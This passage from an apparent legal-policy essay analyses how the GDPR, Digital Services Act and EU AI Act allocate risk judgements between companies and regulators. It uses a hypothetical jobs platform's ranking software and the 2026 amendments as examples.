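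Makers of medicines also produce most of the evidence about their products, but public authorities must examine that evidence and approve a medicine before it can be sold, and they continue to monitor it afterwards. Vargas and De Gregorio describe similar public control over food safety. But the operator of the jobs platform can introduce a new ranking without anyone's permission, even when the DSA requires it to assess the risks first, which leaves regulators mostly reacting to what companies disclose.

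Vargas and De Gregorio also argue that digital harms are hard to measure. An inspector can measure air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre and compare the result with a legal limit, but algorithmic bias and disinformation have no such unit. Companies and regulators therefore rely on constitutional values where the older laws rely on scientific evidence, and ask whether a service interferes disproportionately with rights or democracy.

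The 2026 risk reports partly support this. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all such videos on the platform. Without the total number of AI-generated videos, nobody can tell how well the labelling works. But the claim that values have replaced evidence is too strong. The European Commission told Meta to use the best available scientific information about scammers' tactics, and it accepted a plan from Temu that depends on metrics. The operator of the jobs platform can also count unfair rankings quite accurately, though it needs a judgement about values, not a measurement, to decide how many would justify a slower or more expensive service.

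Vargas and De Gregorio concede three dangers. People's rights may suffer serious interference before any regulator acts. Companies have wide discretion, and the authorities depend on the companies' own assessments. Because constitutional values are vague, the law is less predictable, which harms the single market. The Meta case illustrates the first two dangers, since the company had submitted four yearly reports on scam advertisements before the Commission reached even a provisional view.

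This account seems to reverse the one from 2022, but the two are compatible because they make different comparisons. De Gregorio and Dunn compared three digital laws with one another and wrote that the balancing task moves progressively from the regulated company to the regulator, from the GDPR through the DSA to the AI Act. The DSA does take away from companies some decisions that the GDPR leaves to them. Vargas and De Gregorio compare all three laws with the regulation of medicines and food, where public authorities decide much more, and write that decision-making "migrates decisively toward private actors" in digital law as a whole. Their comparison makes the shift described in 2022 look smaller, since even the DSA, in the middle of De Gregorio and Dunn's spectrum, leaves the first judgement of the most serious risks it covers to the companies that cause them.

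## How the AI Act fixes levels of risk in the law

In De Gregorio and Dunn's scheme, the AI Act is the most top-down of the three laws. The proposal they studied sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by their use. The final law of June 2024 kept the four levels, but the European Parliament and the Council changed what belongs in them.

| Level | Example from the article | Rule in the 2021 draft | Main change in the 2024 law |
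|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | A talking toy that encourages children to do something dangerous | Nobody may sell or use it | More bans, for example on inferring emotions at work |
| **High risk** | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Allowed under detailed requirements | Some providers may exempt a listed system |
| **Limited risk** | A chatbot | People must know that they are talking to a machine | Providers must also mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form |
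| **Minimal risk** | A spam filter | No specific duties | A general duty to promote AI literacy among staff |

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and policing.

### Why De Gregorio and Dunn call it top-down

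A provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, had no say in these levels. De Gregorio and Dunn point out that the draft banned some practices regardless of a company's own assessment. The Commission could extend the high-risk list using criteria such as how many people a system affects and whether they can undo the harm, but these criteria were meant to guide the Commission, not companies. De Gregorio and Dunn describe the provider's freedom to manage risk as residual, because detailed rules governed its risk management system and it had to meet many other requirements.

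De Gregorio and Dunn think that fixing levels of risk in the law weakens accountability, since the provider answers mostly for carrying out safeguards that the legislature chose. The draft also reversed the pattern of the Digital Services Act, which gives the most freedom to the platforms that carry the most risk. Under the AI Act, a company has less freedom as the risk rises. They conclude that this brings the law nearer to command and control, though a spam filter and a CV sorter still face very different rules.

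The word "residual" probably understates how much the provider has to decide. Both the draft and Article 9 of the final law require the risk that remains after all safeguards to be "acceptable". Neither text gives a figure, so the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable. Other requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, are just as open. For recruitment software and most other listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

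De Gregorio and Dunn also describe the categories as "set in stone" and the balancing as mainly the Commission's task. The legislature has since moved several uses from one level to another. In the article, emotion recognition is a limited-risk use that requires only a notice to the people concerned. The final law forbids it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists it as high-risk elsewhere. The Commission can amend the high-risk list if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, but only the legislature can change the bans.

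### Judgement returned to companies in 2024

Article 6(3) of the final law lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check for departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for somebody else's assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database, and an authority can overrule the decision. This exemption, which was not in the draft, restores a bottom-up judgement about the level of risk, but only for minor tools.

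Under Article 27, some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must assess how most kinds of listed system would affect fundamental rights before using them. The assessment must cover who could suffer harm and what the deployer will do if it happens. The duty resembles a data protection impact assessment but covers far fewer organisations. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It gives these deployers some role in judging risk, but the Act still fixes the system's category and the provider's duties.

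Articles 51 to 55 go further. They concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which hardly fit a scheme based on particular uses and which the 2021 draft did not mention. The most capable of them count as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each fragment of text it learns from:

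training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments.

A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

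Once a model is in the group, its provider must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law does not list the risks or the remedies. A 2025 code of practice, which providers can sign to show compliance, names four risks that every signatory must examine, including help with large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. But each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Much as under the Digital Services Act, the law sets a threshold and the company then makes its own assessment. De Gregorio and Dunn's term "top-down" therefore fits the rules on uses much better than the rules on the most capable models.

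### The jobs platform's ranking software

The recruitment entry in Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The operator of the jobs platform cannot use the exemption for its ranking software, because evaluating applicants from their personal data is profiling. It could probably use the exemption for a tool that only finds duplicate applications.

The operator, as the provider, must examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. It must also run a risk management system, certify its own compliance and register the software. Employers who use the ranking are probably deployers. A city council would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before hiring through the platform, but a private furniture shop would not.

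The AI Act classifies the software regardless of the operator's view, but the operator still has to judge how much unfairness is acceptable. In the earlier example, the software produced 240,000 unfair rankings from 24 million applications a year. If removing career gaps from the software cut that number to 60,000, the operator could also pay people to check the lowest-ranked tenth of applications, which would cut it to 10,000. At two minutes each, these 2.4 million checks would take 80,000 hours and, at €30 an hour, cost €2.4 million. That is €48 for each unfair ranking avoided, and the Act does not settle whether this is too much to pay.

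### Bans and the optimal balance

De Gregorio and Dunn argue that dividing systems into categories is a search for an optimal balance. The law's flat bans are the hardest part to reconcile with this argument, because a ban looks like the maximal precaution that Vermeule warns against. In one way a ban is even stricter than the licensing of medicines, which allows a company to get a medicine approved by showing that it is safe enough. No evidence will get a social scoring system approved.

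A ban can still be the best choice if the practice has little value or if judging case by case would produce too many mistakes. The exceptions suggest that the legislature considered the drawbacks of a ban. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for an abducted child if they meet strict conditions. Most AI systems need no permission, so the law as a whole is not precautionary.

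But one can call almost any ban optimal by giving the harm enough weight. The claim is informative about the AI Act only if the legislature compared harms with benefits, and critics doubt that it did.

### Criticism from two directions

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) cites De Gregorio and Dunn for the aim they describe and accepts it. He argues that important provisions of the AI Act do not follow this aim, so the law regulates too much in some places and too little in others.

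Ebers's first complaint is that the AI Act doesn't properly weigh risks against benefits. Some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does too. He concedes that the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, though only as one factor among many.

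Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added categories with little or no explanation. He calls the result a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". His clearest example is the threshold for general-purpose models. He says that the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger, since smaller models can be just as risky, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold.

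His examples of badly drawn categories are more mixed. Tools that detect duplicates in a dataset can fall within the high-risk list, and the provider has to justify an exemption. This criticism is reasonable, although the burden is fairly light. He also objects that the law leaves out autonomous weapons and most rules for self-driving vehicles, which are more dangerous. But these gaps reflect a division of responsibilities more than a judgement that the risk is low. The EU left military uses to national governments and international law, and it plans to put equivalent requirements for vehicles into vehicle legislation.

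Ebers also objects that the broad definition of AI puts predictable software under the same strict duties as machine learning, and that companies face overlapping rules. For instance, the GDPR and the AI Act both require human involvement in some automated decisions, but on different terms. He thinks the Commission can fix much of this by issuing guidelines and amending the lists. His examples weaken the claim that the AI Act achieves an optimal balance, but they do less to weaken De Gregorio and Dunn's more modest claim that it seeks one.

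Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), who both worked on AI policy at the digital rights organisation Access Now, criticise the AI Act in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They regard the GDPR as rights-based and argue that moving away from that model undermines the protection of human rights. Under the GDPR, a person's right to see their data applies at any level of risk, but their protection under the AI Act depends mostly on the system's category. The final law added a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only those that rely on a listed high-risk system, so people cannot claim it for a harmful use that the legislature left off the list.

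Ebers partly agrees. He says a risk-based approach suits fundamental rights badly because it tends to look at harm across society and can dismiss a grave injury to one person. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026), replies that rights work within the AI Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers", meaning they help determine when duties begin. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) questions the contrast itself, arguing that rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act serve in practice to manage risk and balance interests. Though meant as a criticism, this is close to De Gregorio and Dunn's own description.

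The GDPR still applies to AI systems that process personal data, so the applicant keeps her rights of access and erasure however the AI Act regulates the software. Leufer and Hidvegi's objection is therefore strongest for harms that data protection law does not cover.

### Proportionality as the common feature

The goal that De Gregorio and Dunn say the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act share has a more basic problem. If an optimal balance just means proportionality, every other EU law shares that goal too, because Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union requires all EU action to be proportionate.

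In their workshop paper, Dunn and De Gregorio argue that having different rules for different levels of risk is the "core essence" of proportionality in EU digital policy. On this view, the three laws are distinctive because they build proportionality into their structure, while other laws need only satisfy it as an outside limit.

This separates them from a flat rule such as a ban on asbestos, but not from older risk-based laws. The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, with simple bandages in the lowest and pacemakers in the highest, and the duties increase with the class. The reply also confuses two legal tests. The test under Article 5(4) is whether the EU is doing more than it needs to, while the test under the Charter is whether a limit on a right is justified. A simpler form for companies to fill in might satisfy the first test without helping to satisfy the second.

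### The 2026 amendments

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act moved faster than the changes to the GDPR. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Its largest change delays the duties for listed high-risk systems, including recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the recitals, this is because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

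The amendments move the judgement of risk in both directions. The legislature added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers a general image generator only if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, and it has exceptions for medical uses. It is a fairly good example of an optimizing ban, because its drafters tried to keep legitimate uses.

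In the other direction, the definition of "safety component" is now narrower and depends on the purpose that the provider gives the system. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission also wanted to end the registration of listed systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3). That proposal failed, although the registration form became simpler, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers can still decide that a listed system is exempt, but they must account for that decision publicly.

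The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote of 16 June, presents the changes as helping companies while leaving the risk-based approach intact. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Of its two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari spoke of pressing "the pause button" and cutting red tape, while Michael McNamara stressed legal certainty and the new ban.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, welcomes the ban but calls the reform more cosmetic than real. She argues that the AI Act's problems lie in its design. The same technical standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, too few inspection bodies can assess products under several laws at once, and only a few developers can tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold. A company that lacks a usable standard today may still lack one in December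 2027. She is right that a new date does not improve a standard, but she gives the reform too little credit, because the European Parliament also removed overlapping requirements for machinery, one of the duplications Ebers had criticised. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch objects in *The AI Omnibus* that the EU has rolled back safeguards before they applied.

For the jobs platform, the AI Act's requirements are delayed by sixteen months. At 20,000 unfair rankings a month, the platform would produce 320,000 during the delay if the operator changed nothing. The operator must still meet its duties under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act in that time. The recitals of the 2026 law also make the Digital Services Act's risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining AI built into a very large platform. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the Commission will therefore begin with the operator's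 own account of its risks.
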